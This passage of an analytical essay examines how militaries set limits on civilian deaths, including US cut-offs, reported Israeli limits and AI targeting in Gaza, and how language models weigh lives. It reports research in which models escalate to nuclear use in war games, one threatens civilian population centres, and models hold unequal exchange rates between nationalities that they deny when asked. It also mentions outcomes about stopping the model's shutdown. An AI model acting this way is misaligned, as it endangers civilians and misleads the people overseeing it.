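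Another source in the same article calls the cut-off value the number of civilians "you're allowed to kill without going to higher-ups". The lawyer describes the rule correctly, but this description may be closer to how staff in a busy headquarters experience it. Below the cut-off, no superior has to ask whether the target is worth the deaths. If the local commander does not ask either, the cut-off in effect permits those deaths.

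The threshold also gives officers a reason to keep estimates low, because an estimate of 11 means a delay while a superior considers the strike and an estimate of 10 does not. An officer may lower the estimate by choosing a smaller bomb, which is the purpose of the procedure, but he may also defeat that purpose by assuming that a few more residents have left.

### Why the cut-off changed between campaigns

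Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting at the Pentagon during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, has said that strikes expected to kill 30 or more civilians went to the defence secretary or the president. In Afghanistan, General Stanley McChrystal wanted tighter limits. He argued that forces could win tactically and still lose the war by alienating the people, according to Defense One's *Protecting Civilians Still Matters in Great-Power Conflict* (2019). The military began to track reports of civilian casualties, pay condolence money and restrict operations at night. Defense One also cites research by Andrew Shaver and Jacob Shapiro, who found that in 2007 and 2008 Iraqis responded to civilian harm by sharing less intelligence.

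American commanders loosened the limits again in the war against the Islamic State. Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) links the change to a new strategy of retaking the Iraqi city of Ramadi, raiding the group's leaders and pressuring Raqqa in Syria. In some areas, commanders could now accept up to 10 expected civilian deaths. Under the earlier limit of zero, they could strike only targets such as an isolated machine-gun position, where a strike had no chance of killing a civilian.

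Commanders changed the number because they had reassessed how badly they needed the targets and how much civilian deaths would harm the campaign, not because anyone in Washington argued that a civilian's life was worth less in Raqqa than in Kabul. This supports Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument that aims shift during a war. Someone still had to use judgment to set the number, and BuzzFeed News reports that there was no clear-cut method for doing so.

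A limit on expected deaths restrains anyone only if the estimates are roughly right, and checking them requires finding out who died. Crawford (2016) notes that the United States had made about 7,400 airstrikes in Iraq and Syria and acknowledged 15 civilian deaths, or one for every 493 strikes. If the average strike had killed 0.05 civilians, the total would have been 370. PBS reports that the Pentagon relied mainly on satellites, drones and surveillance flights to check for civilian casualties. A Pentagon spokesman conceded that the Pentagon could not be sure everyone it had killed was a combatant.

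Journalists have found deaths that the military missed or concealed. The Intercept (2022) describes a drone strike in Kabul that American officials had defended as righteous until The New York Times showed that it had killed 10 civilians, seven of them children. If the people who estimate civilian deaths never learn of such errors, they will repeat them, and a cut-off value of 10 may allow many more than 10 deaths.

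The Pentagon removed the cut-off value from its doctrine in 2018, with little publicity. Defense Daily reported in 2021 that officials had not decided whether to bring it back or use a measure without numbers. No later public announcement appears to have settled this, and commanders may still set limits in classified orders. The value was useful because it brought the strikes with the highest expected tolls to someone senior. A rule that required only "appropriate" approval would be easier to ignore.

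### The reported limits in Gaza

On 7 October 2023 Hamas led an attack on Israel that killed about 1,200 people, and Israel began bombing Gaza the same day. The New York Times later investigated the rules for those strikes, using dozens of military documents and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and other sources. Ynet's *IDF changed rules of engagement shortly after October 7 attack, report claims* summarises the findings.

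| Period | Reported limit on civilians at risk |
|---|---|
| Earlier conflicts with Hamas | Usually none per strike, sometimes up to 5, rarely 10 or more |
| From 7 October 2023 | Up to 20 per strike, on a mid-ranking officer's approval |
| From 8 October | Also up to 500 a day across all strikes |
| From 10 October | No daily limit |
| From November | Per-strike limit halved for low-priority targets |

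+972 Magazine (2024), an Israeli outlet, had already published similar claims from six Israeli intelligence officers. Dawn's *Israeli officers say AI permitted killing 15-20 civilians* (2024) reports that this number was allowed for each junior Hamas operative. The officers also said that the military had several times authorised killing more than 100 civilians for a senior commander, according to an English text of the article in the AI Incident Database, a public archive.

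These reported limits were closer to weights than the American cut-off value was, because they rose with the target's importance. If the military would accept 20 civilian deaths to kill a junior fighter and 100 to kill a commander, it treated the commander as worth five times as many. But a strike that risked 19 civilian deaths passed the same test as one that risked none.

In 2014, according to Ynet, the Israeli military telephoned the neighbours of Shaldan al-Najjar, an Islamic Jihad commander, and gave other warnings before it bombed his house, and everyone got out, including him. On 10 October 2023 it bombed a house he was visiting without warning, killing him and 20 members of his extended family. The earlier warnings had saved the civilians but let the target escape, so there was a real trade-off. But an officer who is allowed to risk 20 civilians has less reason to look for a way to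 attack without risking any.

The Israeli military confirmed to the newspaper that it had changed its rules for approving strikes, and said it had always acted lawfully. A senior officer explained that Israel believed it faced an existential threat, with attackers still inside the country and a second invasion possible from Lebanon. The military told The Guardian that Hamas uses civilians as human shields and that Israeli strikes follow the rules of proportionality and precaution.

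### What the software reportedly did

Israel's Lavender system reportedly marked people as suspected members of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Another system, called the Gospel or Habsora, reportedly suggested buildings to bomb. A third, Where's Daddy?, alerted the military when people on Lavender's list went home, according to The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*. One officer said that colleagues treated Lavender's output as if it were a human decision, +972 Magazine reports.

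The military disputes much of this. It denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts who is one, and said that its analysts must verify targets independently, according to The Washington Times (2024). Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) quotes the military describing Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it may attack. But an article in the AI Incident Database notes that the military had earlier acknowledged using automatic tools to produce targets quickly. A database that analysts search and a program that ranks suspects could be the same software, so much of the dispute is about how people used it. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British think tank RUSI, concludes that speed mattered more than accuracy, but adds that outsiders cannot fully check the reports without access to the systems.

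Two reported features would have weakened even a carefully chosen limit on civilian deaths. One is how the military estimated the number of civilians present. According to Ynet, it often used a simple model based on mobile-phone activity across a wide area, instead of watching individual buildings as it had before. Suppose phone activity in a neighbourhood falls to a quarter of its usual level. The model would then estimate that 10 people are in a building that normally houses 40. If relatives from other districts have taken shelter there, the true figure may be 60, and an officer with a limit of 20 would approve the strike. Human Rights Watch (2024) similarly found that four of the military's digital tools used faulty data and inexact approximations.

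The other is misidentification. According to another Ynet article, intelligence officers said that a sample check had found Lavender to be 90 per cent accurate. The list reportedly held 37,000 names, a figure that UPI (2024) takes from The Guardian. If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of those people were listed wrongly. Like the farmers in the body count, they would be counted as enemies. A strike on one of them would bring no military advantage, yet that person's death would not count towards the 20.

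### A fixed limit on a growing list

With a limit of 20 civilians per strike, the most deaths that the rule permits is 20 times the number of strikes.

| Strikes | Civilian deaths within the limit |
|---|---|
| 25 | 500 |
| 100 | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 20,000 |
| 37,000 | 740,000 |

The total in the last row is nearly a third of Gaza's population of 2.3 million. It is a maximum, not an estimate, because the military did not strike every name on the list and many strikes put fewer people at risk. No government would openly approve such a total, but officers could reach any total in the table without any one of them exceeding his limit. Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* counts 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people, for a total of at least 2,040 deaths.

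Cutting the limit per strike from 20 civilian deaths to 10 allows the same total if the military bombs twice as many targets, but a daily limit stays the same however many targets are on the list. Under a limit of 500 deaths a day, officers could approve 25 strikes that risked 20 civilians each or 100 that risked five, and they would have to decide which targets mattered most. Michael Schmitt, a law professor at West Point, warned that officers might read such a limit as a quota. Israeli sources told the newspaper that the limit was a precaution.

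When the limit on civilian deaths is fixed, a longer target list can also lower the military value gained per death. Suppose a commander gives the first target on a list 100 points of military value and thinks this justifies risking up to 20 civilians, or five points per death. The ten-thousandth target might be worth only 10 points. At the same rate, it would justify risking two civilians, but the fixed limit still allows 20, at half a point per death.

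Software could have this effect without setting any values. The military reportedly used up its pre-war list of targets within days and then relied heavily on AI to find more. Before such tools, a shortage of targets limited the total number of deaths in practice, whatever an officer could approve in a single strike. If a program removes the shortage, a per-strike limit that people chose for a few hundred strikes applies to thousands, and someone should reconsider whether it is right.

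How much of the harm in Gaza came about this way is unknown. People decided to include junior fighters, set the limit at 20 and dropped the daily total. They might have bombed almost as much using lists analysts had compiled by hand. The episode is also not clear evidence for trusting judgment over numbers. When the daily limit ended, officers could approve any number of strikes they considered lawful, so each decision depended more on their judgment. About a dozen sources said some officers had become much less strict about procedure after the shock of 7 October. A limit on total deaths that those officers could not change might have restrained them, especially if a senior commander had also had to review the campaign each time the total reached it.

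## What weights language models apply in war scenarios

People chose the numbers in all of these wars. If a staff instead asks a language model to rank its plans without saying what matters, the ranking depends on weights the model acquired in training. The model contains no table of weights for considerations such as lives, so researchers have to infer them from its answers, much as economists inferred the dollar value of a soldier's life from the U.S. Army's spending on tanks.

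One way to measure these weights is a conjoint experiment, in which researchers describe a situation many times, vary several features independently and measure how much each feature changes the answer. Another is to ask the model to choose between pairs of outcomes thousands of times, then calculate which numerical values best explain its choices. Both methods are much cheaper with models than with people, because a researcher can ask a model the same question a hundred times.

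### An experiment on the decision to invade

In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) ran a conjoint experiment on GPT-4o-mini, a small, inexpensive OpenAI model. He asked it to act as the leader of a nuclear-armed country and give a rating from 0 to 100 for whether it would order an invasion within a month. The five scenarios resemble recent or feared wars, such as an attack on a country suspected of rebuilding weapons of mass destruction and a landing on a self-governing island.

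Each scenario included seven facts, each with two possible values. That gave 128 versions of each scenario, or 640 across all five. Chupilkin ran each version 100 times, for 64,000 answers in total. The last column of the table shows the average change in the score when a fact went from its low value to its high one.

| Factor | Low value | High value | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic support | 25% | 65% | +25.6 |
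| Probability of victory | 30% or less | 70% or more | +22.9 |
| International condemnation | Limited | Universal | −8.9 |
| Deaths among the invading troops | 1,000 or fewer | 10,000 or more | −7.6 |
| Economic shock | 2% of GDP or less | 5% of GDP or more | −6.5 |
| Civilian deaths in the invaded country | 5,000 or fewer | 10,000 or more | −5.7 |
| Window of opportunity | Stable for a year | Closing soon | +1.1 |

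The average score was 35, and about one answer in five was above 50. In his summary, Chupilkin says each cost had around half the effect of domestic support or probable victory, but in his figures support and victory each moved the score 2.6 to 4.5 times as much as any single cost. All four costs together lowered the score by about 29 points, only slightly more than high domestic support raised it.

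Chupilkin finds it concerning that civilian deaths mattered least of the four downsides, but that ranking depends on the range used for each. The step for civilians covers about 5,000 deaths and the step for soldiers about 9,000. If we take the ends of those ranges literally, 1,000 civilian deaths lowered the score by about 1.1 points and 1,000 military deaths by about 0.8, so the model gave the death of a foreign civilian slightly more weight than the death of one of its own soldiers.

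The model's trade-off between civilian deaths and domestic support is harder to defend, since one extra percentage point of support offset about 560 deaths. This figure is rough because the "10,000 or more" category has no upper limit, and labels such as "high" and "severe" may have influenced the model more than the numbers beside them.

### When the war is popular

Deaths lowered the score more when domestic support was high. Military deaths lowered it by 10.4 points when the public backed the war and 4.8 when it did not, and civilian deaths lowered it by 7.2 and 4.2 points respectively. Chupilkin contrasts this with the common assumption that human leaders can disregard casualties when they have support at home. He also suggests a simpler explanation, that low support already pushes the score towards zero and leaves other factors little room to lower it.

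The simpler explanation fits the figures better. When support was low, the effect of probable victory, a benefit, also fell by about half, from 30.9 points to 14.8. Victory moved the score about three times as much as military deaths did in both cases, so the trade-off rate between them hardly changed. But an additive model with fixed weights would predict the same change in score at every level of support, so it describes the language model's answers only approximately.

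Repeated answers to the same version also differed more when support was high or victory was likely, which were the cases where the model leaned most towards war. A staff that asked only once could get an unusual answer without knowing it.

### Different models, different weights

Chupilkin repeated one scenario, which closely resembles Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, with four other models.

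| Model | Average score | Domestic support | Probable victory | Civilian deaths | Military deaths | Condemnation | Closing window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.7 | +26.4 | +24.9 | −3.9 | −5.0 | −8.5 | −1.2 |
| GPT-4o | 2.1 | +1.0 | +1.6 | −0.4 | −0.9 | −2.3 | +1.7 |
| Claude Haiku 3.0 | 26.5 | +6.2 | +3.9 | −5.3 | −1.6 | −9.6 | −0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 39.1 | +18.7 | −7.7 | −2.3 | −16.7 | −7.6 | +19.3 |
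| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.6 | +13.5 | +9.4 | −5.1 | −5.6 | −6.6 | +1.8 |

Chupilkin's table shows results that are only partly consistent across models, although he calls them remarkably consistent. In every model, domestic support raised the score and condemnation lowered it, but the other weights vary widely. GPT-4o almost never favoured invading, which Chupilkin thinks is probably due to stricter restrictions from its developer. Claude Sonnet 3.5 gave invasion lower scores when victory was likely, an odd result that makes him suspect the model struggled with the scenario.

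The two Claude models, both from Anthropic, also differ in whose deaths they weight more heavily. By the same rough arithmetic as before, Haiku gave one foreign civilian's death the weight of nearly six friendly soldiers' deaths, while Sonnet gave one soldier's death the weight of about four civilians' deaths. Sonnet's weight for civilian deaths is not statistically distinguishable from zero. A staff that switched from one model to the other could unintentionally reverse its priorities.

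The experiment has other limits. No people answered the same questions, so the results can't show whether the models differ from human leaders. The questions were about whether to invade, but a military staff more often has to choose among ways of carrying out a mission. None of the seven facts concerns liberty or morale. Developers have since released newer models, so the numbers are a poor guide to the software a headquarters would buy today. The method is still useful, because a staff could run the same kind of test on its own plans in an afternoon.

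### Exchange rates between lives

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues studied 23 models by asking which of two outcomes each model would prefer. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from receiving a coffee mug to stopping an attempt to shut the model down. They put each selected pair to the model 20 times, ten in each order, to cancel out any tendency to favour the first option.

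They then looked for numbers that would explain the answers. Each outcome x gets an average utility μ(x), which measures how much the model favours it, and a variance σ²(x), which allows for inconsistent answers. The chance that the model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If x and y have equal utility, the formula gives 50 per cent, and the figure rises towards 100 as x's advantage grows. A computer adjusts the utilities until the predicted percentages match the observed ones as closely as possible.

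The utilities fitted large models' preferences well. When Mazeika and colleagues tested the utilities on held-back pairs, those for GPT-4o predicted its preference 92 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a simulated model that answered at random. The largest models also rarely preferred A to B, B to C and then C to A. Their answers therefore contain a fairly coherent ranking that nobody wrote for them.

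To compare lives, the researchers varied the number of people in each outcome and fitted a curve for each group:

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

N is the number of people, and a and b are constants for the group. On such a curve, going from 10 people to 20 adds as much utility as going from 1,000 to 2,000. Psychologists have found a weaker form of this insensitivity to numbers in people. A model that ranked plans this way would give similar scores to two plans that both killed very many people.

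When two groups have the same a, the exchange rate between their lives is e raised to the power of the difference in b divided by a. With a equal to 1, a difference of 2.3 means ten lives in one group count the same as one life in the other. For GPT-4o, Mazeika and colleagues report a rate of roughly ten American lives to one Japanese life. The model also ranked lives in Pakistan above those in China, and lives in China above those in the United States. They add that the model may answer that it has no such preference when someone asks it directly.

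### How far the rates depend on wording

These exchange rates are much less secure than the rankings they are based on. In the original question, the model chose which of two states of the world it would prefer, such as one where some people from one country are saved from a terminal illness or one where some people from another country are. The question did not specify what happened to the people in the option the model rejected. The model could therefore treat the options as two pieces of news and pick the more welcome one, rather than decide who lives.

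In an informal rerun with the published code, GPT-4o traded about 6.2 American lives for one Japanese life under the original wording. When each option also stated that the people in the other group would die, the rate fell to about 1.7. The two wordings may describe different situations, in which case the answers need not match. But a staff choosing between plans faces the second kind of situation, in which sparing one group means losing another.

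Mazeika and colleagues checked whether their results held up under changes in wording. They translated the questions into other languages, introduced typing errors, rephrased the request, relabelled the options and placed the questions inside long software logs. The utilities stayed highly correlated. But none of these changes explicitly stated what the model was giving up, and a high correlation across hundreds of varied outcomes can coexist with a large change in one exchange rate. In the formula above, if the difference in b shrinks from 2.3 to 0.5, the rate falls from 10 to about 1.6, yet a shift of that size in a few outcomes would hardly affect the overall correlation.

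Earlier tests of models' moral choices had the same problem. Oh and Demberg re-examined them in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* and found that the way researchers had presented the options distorted the results. Models' answers to a quiz also predict their other behaviour imperfectly. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60 per cent of the time.

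### Models in a nuclear crisis

Simulated crises test how models weigh competing considerations over a series of decisions, against an opponent who reacts. Two studies from 2024 used this approach with models that are now old. According to Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts, and Lamparth and colleagues found that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China.

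Payne, who had told the Lords committee about the RAND war game, ran 21 games between three newer models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model led a nuclear-armed state. Every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw the actions described in words, but Payne gave each one a number for his analysis, such as 450 for the first use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war.

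None of the three models ever chose any of the eight actions that involved giving something up, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear war was rare, and only Gemini chose it deliberately.

Time limits changed the results most. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline but won six of its eight games with one. Its highest action per game rose from a median of 175 (nuclear posturing) to 900. Claude won all six of its games without a deadline but only two of six with one, although its escalation level stayed about the same.

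A deadline can be a good reason to put more weight on speed, as with the ceasefire that would begin in 36 hours, but it is a poor reason to care less about avoiding nuclear war. If GPT-5.2 becomes less restrained whenever time runs short, an army that tested it only on planning problems without deadlines would overestimate its restraint. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other details of those scenarios may explain some of the change.

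The games also had no human players, so they can't be used to compare the models with people. Because the games had winners and losers, a model that never concedes in them may be following the scoring more than any weight it would apply elsewhere. Some instructions also encouraged boldness, such as a warning to a leader that the opportunity might not come again. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial, and his results are better evidence that weights change with context than of what those weights would be in a real headquarters.

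### What would make a weight wrong

The easiest standard for judging a model's weights is the commander's own instructions. Suppose a staff asks a model to choose between a plan that takes 24 hours and kills 40 people and a slower one that kills 30. The staff keeps lengthening the slower plan until the model switches to the faster one. If the model switches at 34 hours, it will accept ten hours of delay to avoid ten deaths, or one hour per death. That would probably satisfy a commander who had asked for 55 minutes per death, but not one who had asked for three hours. The staff can't use this test if the commander hasn't given a rate.

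Public opinion is a weaker standard, because survey answers vary with country, politics and wording. Most of the Americans surveyed preferred the nuclear strike on Iran, but a model that rejected it would not obviously be wrong. Surveys are more useful for spotting weights that almost nobody holds, such as zero weight on a foreign civilian's death.

Some weights are wrong under the law, whatever a commander or the public wants. In one of Payne's games, Gemini threatened to launch its missiles at the enemy's population centres. A plan to do so would break the ban on deliberate attacks on civilians. The rule of proportionality also covers civilians of every nationality, so a planning program that counted ten civilians from one country as equal to one from another would misapply it. But the law doesn't specify how many hours are worth one life, so most of the weights in a staff's table have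 to be settled in some other way.

A model can also weigh the same outcomes differently when the wording changes. Suppose the staff repeats its test, describing the same plans by how many people survive instead of how many die, and the model now switches at 54 hours, or three hours per death. With the other weights in the invented assault on a town unchanged, a rate of one hour per death favours plan A and a rate of three hours favours plan B, so the wording of the question would determine which plan the commander saw ranked first.

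This last test is the most practical one for a buyer to run first because it needs no agreement about values. A failure shows that the model's ranking is unreliable, but a pass proves much less, because a model that ignored civilian deaths altogether would also give the same answer under every wording.

### Where the weights come from

Much of a model's ranking probably comes from its training text. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have more similar utilities, even when different companies built them, and suggest that overlapping training data is the reason. If so, getting the same ranking from three models gives a military staff less confirmation than it seems, since all three may have learned it from the same books and websites.

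Developers then adjust the model, often by having people rate its answers and training it to produce more of the kind they rate highly. Payne suspects this explains GPT-5.2's restraint when it had no deadline, because raters tend to reward diplomatic language. Even in its most extreme moves, the model described its strikes as limited to military targets. He concedes that nobody outside OpenAI can prove the connection. If he is right, raters judging whether a chatbot sounded helpful and harmless also influenced how it would handle a nuclear crisis.

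Developers can also change the weights on purpose. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. A citizens' assembly is a group chosen to represent the public, but here language models played the citizens, using profiles from the US census. The model's agreement with the assembly's majority choices rose from 73 to 91 per cent. The experiment shows that retraining can move a model towards chosen preferences, though these were simulated rather than collected from real Americans.

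A commander's instructions can override some of these weights, as the triage experiments with prompted profiles showed, though models followed some profiles poorly. For anything the instructions leave out, the model relies on its training. If an officer specifies how to trade lives against hours but forgets about detention, the model still ranks the options, and the weight it learned to give detention affects the ranking.

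### Anthropic and the Department of War

Developers also influence military decisions through their terms of use, which set constraints rather than weights. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a public dispute over such limits in 2026 with the US Department of Defense, which the administration now calls the Department of War.

MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. According to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026), the company argues that AI models are not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates rights. Better models could overcome the first objection, but greater accuracy would not affect the second,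 which concerns liberty.

On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk and ordered military contractors to cut ties with it. The label is meant for suppliers that might let an enemy sabotage military systems. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* reports that the company had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic sued on 9 March, and a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the measures later that month.

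The government argued that a private company should not be able to constrain military action, and that Anthropic's restrictions left the Pentagon unsure how it could use Claude and might disable military systems during an operation. On 27 August, Lin ruled largely for Anthropic. She called the measures "illegal and baseless" and found that officials had punished the company for publicly criticising the government. She also found that Anthropic had no secret access to models already deployed in national security systems.

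The ruling rested on free speech, fair procedure and the wording of the law on supply chains, and did not decide who should set the limits. National Law Review's *Anthropic v. DoW* notes that the government keeps its right to choose an AI supplier other than Anthropic. At the end of August, a second lawsuit was still pending in Washington over a separate designation that could exclude the company from civilian government contracts.

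Both sides have a reasonable claim. Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument about authority favours the Pentagon, because voters can remove a government that sets bad priorities for its armed forces but cannot remove a company's executives. But Anthropic was declining to sell its product for two purposes, not trying to choose the army's plans, and the Pentagon could buy from a competitor. The company's influence would be harder to justify if no competitor offered a comparable model, or if every developer imposed the same limits.

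A government can read a supplier's terms of use, object to them and go to court, but no contract states how much weight a model has learned to give to considerations such as lives or speed. A supplier could fully accept "all lawful purposes" and still deliver a model like GPT-4o, which advised against almost every invasion in Chupilkin's test, or Claude Sonnet 3.5, which tended to favour war when the chance to act was running out. The Pentagon could require suppliers to measure and report such tendencies before a sale, using conjoint tests on realistic plans, worded in several ways, with and without deadlines. It would then have to decide which results to accept.

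## Whether people still do the weighing when AI prepares the choice

A commander may have the right to set the weights but never use it. This is the danger behind the UK Ministry of Defence's 2018 warning about the "illusion of a human made decision". He may fail to weigh the options because the software determined which options and criteria he sees, because he had no time to compare them, or because he accepted the recommendation without thinking it through. His signature looks the same in every case, so his approval of a plan doesn't prove that he weighed it.

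### Options and criteria that never appear

In the invented assault on a town, plan C, the slow encirclement, suits a commander who would accept four hours of delay to save one life. Suppose a program using the original weights shows him only its two highest-ranked plans, A and B. He compares them carefully and picks B, which kills 22 people, when C would have killed 10. He applied his own values correctly, but he would have rejected B if he had seen all three plans. He never saw C because the program, using its own weights, ranked it last.

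Leaving out a criterion can also reverse the ranking. With all six criteria, A scores 0.60 and B scores 0.555. If the software leaves out liberty, A falls to 0.50 and B to 0.505, so B comes first. The commander is unlikely to notice, because the table doesn't show that a row is missing.

In an article summarised by Small Wars Journal's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (2026), Elise Annett and James Giordano argue that AI systems on Pentagon networks determine "which data are viable and valuable" before they present options to commanders. Wood and colleagues add that the framing of a choice can itself undermine careful consideration. In *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*, Denzel (2026) argues that AI produces plausible plans that hide where judgment is required, so that a headquarters mistakes a complete document for a decision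 about priorities. He thinks the willingness to say no is what headquarters now lack most.

These claims rest on argument rather than measurement, and human staffs filter options too, as Brender's throwaway plans show. AI filtering differs partly in scale. A staff that drops one plan out of four can usually explain why, but if a program drops 197 out of 200, someone must have told it to list them with reasons, and someone else must read the list.

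### Too little time

According to War on the Rocks, a thousand strikes in 24 hours, the pace widely cited for the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, leaves about 86 seconds for each targeting decision. That figure assumes one person decides on every strike in turn without a break. Twenty officers working at the same time would have about 29 minutes per target, and staffs can prepare many opening-day targets before a war begins. No single commander could have weighed every strike at that pace, but several people sharing the work might have.

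The tighter limit is usually the number of people with authority. Suppose 200 of the thousand strikes need a general's approval. Even if she worked all 24 hours of the day, she would have about seven minutes for each. An army can hire more analysts, but it can add more people to approve strikes only by moving the decision down to those with less authority.

Some questions are also easier to drop than others. War on the Rocks explains that in British targeting, a legal adviser considers whether forces could lawfully strike a target and a policy adviser considers whether they should. Only the legal question has established rules. The policy question covers matters such as whether a lawful strike would split a coalition or lose the help of local people. A staff short of time will probably keep the legal check, because skipping it could end in a prosecution, and spend less time discussing whether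 the strike is worth it.

### Accepting the recommendation

People may accept whatever the software recommends even when they have enough time and a full set of options. Psychologists call this automation bias. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice when it is right. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overruled it.

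Horowitz and Kahn tested for automation bias in 2022 with 9,000 adults from the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 US Army cadets at West Point. Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, judging by the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds they classified ten aircraft, with either 10 or 7 seconds for each. They answered, received advice and could then change their answer.

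Kahn and colleagues randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether that source had been extensively tested or was still in testing, and whether the advice was right. In some rounds, participants received no advice. To compare similar groups, the researchers matched the cadets with 702 members of the public who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Except for the practice scores, the table's figures come from the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the answer by eye.

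| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, as a share of all these rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| The same, as a share of rounds where the AI was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right, as a share of all these rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to make a mistake by following the AI. Kahn and colleagues think military training may be the reason but say they can't prove it. Skill probably explains part of the gap, since the public scored 52 per cent in practice, about what guessing would produce, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. But the gap remains after adjusting for practice scores. The cadets also responded sensibly to evidence about the adviser, switching nearly twice as often when it had been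 extensively tested (8.5 per cent of rounds against 4.6). Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made no significant difference.

The figures in the last row probably overstate algorithm aversion. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions included AI advice, so about 524 rounds should have included it. Kahn and colleagues analysed 516, so their count appears to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who was right and kept his answer after learning that the AI agreed would then be counted as having rejected correct advice.

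Deference in a headquarters could easily be worse than in this test. Participants committed themselves to an answer before they saw any advice, whereas a commander who opens a ranked list sees the recommendation first. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. An officer who has watched a system succeed for months has less and less reason to check it, even though it can still fail. The test also could not detect cases where people fail to act because the machine gave no warning, a kind of failure that turned out to matter in Iran.

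Studies of officers' attitudes are more reassuring, but they measure opinions rather than behaviour. An officer who sincerely favours careful oversight can still approve a target without opening the file, especially after approving dozens that night. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko 2026) reports a conjoint experiment from October 2023 with officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Their trust in AI for strategic decisions depended on a combination of technical, operational and oversight considerations. Lushenko and Robert Sparrow had earlier surveyed American cadets. Kahn and colleagues sum up this work as showing that some military groups trust AI in theory but take a conservative view of how armies should use and oversee it.

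### Advice about values

Whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile is a matter of fact, so the aircraft test measures how advice changes people's factual estimates but can't show whether it also changes their values. To test that, researchers could give all the officers the same three plans for the town, with the same predictions, and tell half of them that the AI recommends A and the other half that it recommends C. They could then ask them all how many hours of delay they would accept to prevent one death. If the first group's average were one hour and the second group's three, the recommendation would have changed the officers' trade-off rate, because nothing else differed.

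The effect could be stronger than with aircraft, because a cadet can catch the AI's mistake by looking at a wing tip, while a commander has nothing comparable to check when software implies that a life is worth 55 minutes. It could also be weaker, because people usually hold firmer views about killing than about tail shapes. In the pilot study by Smith and colleagues, civilians trusted an AI more when its triage decisions matched their own, which suggests that they judged the advice by their existing values. But the study measured trust, and a person's values could still drift over months of agreeing with the same system.

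Such a test would work best in software that officers recognise. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), an article in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, used a high-fidelity replica of an AI military targeting system to study how people make decisions with it. Researchers could load a similar replica with plans whose predictions they control, then run the test with and without a deadline.

### Maven and Claude in the war with Iran

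The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. CNN's Lyngaas writes in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that the American military used AI more in this war than in any earlier one. Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, ran the Maven Smart System, which Kahn and colleagues say got information to senior commanders within minutes instead of the hours or days it had taken before. General Michael Kurilla, the former head of Central Command, said the command had built a system able to attack more than a thousand targets every 24 hours, and that his successor, Admiral Brad Cooper, was using it against Iran.

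Accounts of Claude's role differ. Lyngaas's sources say tools such as Claude sifted data to flag potential targets for commanders. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. War on the Rocks goes further and describes Maven, running Claude, as helping generate and prioritize targets.

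When a program marks a point on a map, an officer still has to decide whether it is worth attacking, but a program that puts targets in order of priority has already applied a rule for ranking them. None of these accounts gives that rule or names the person who approved it.

### The strike on the school at Minab

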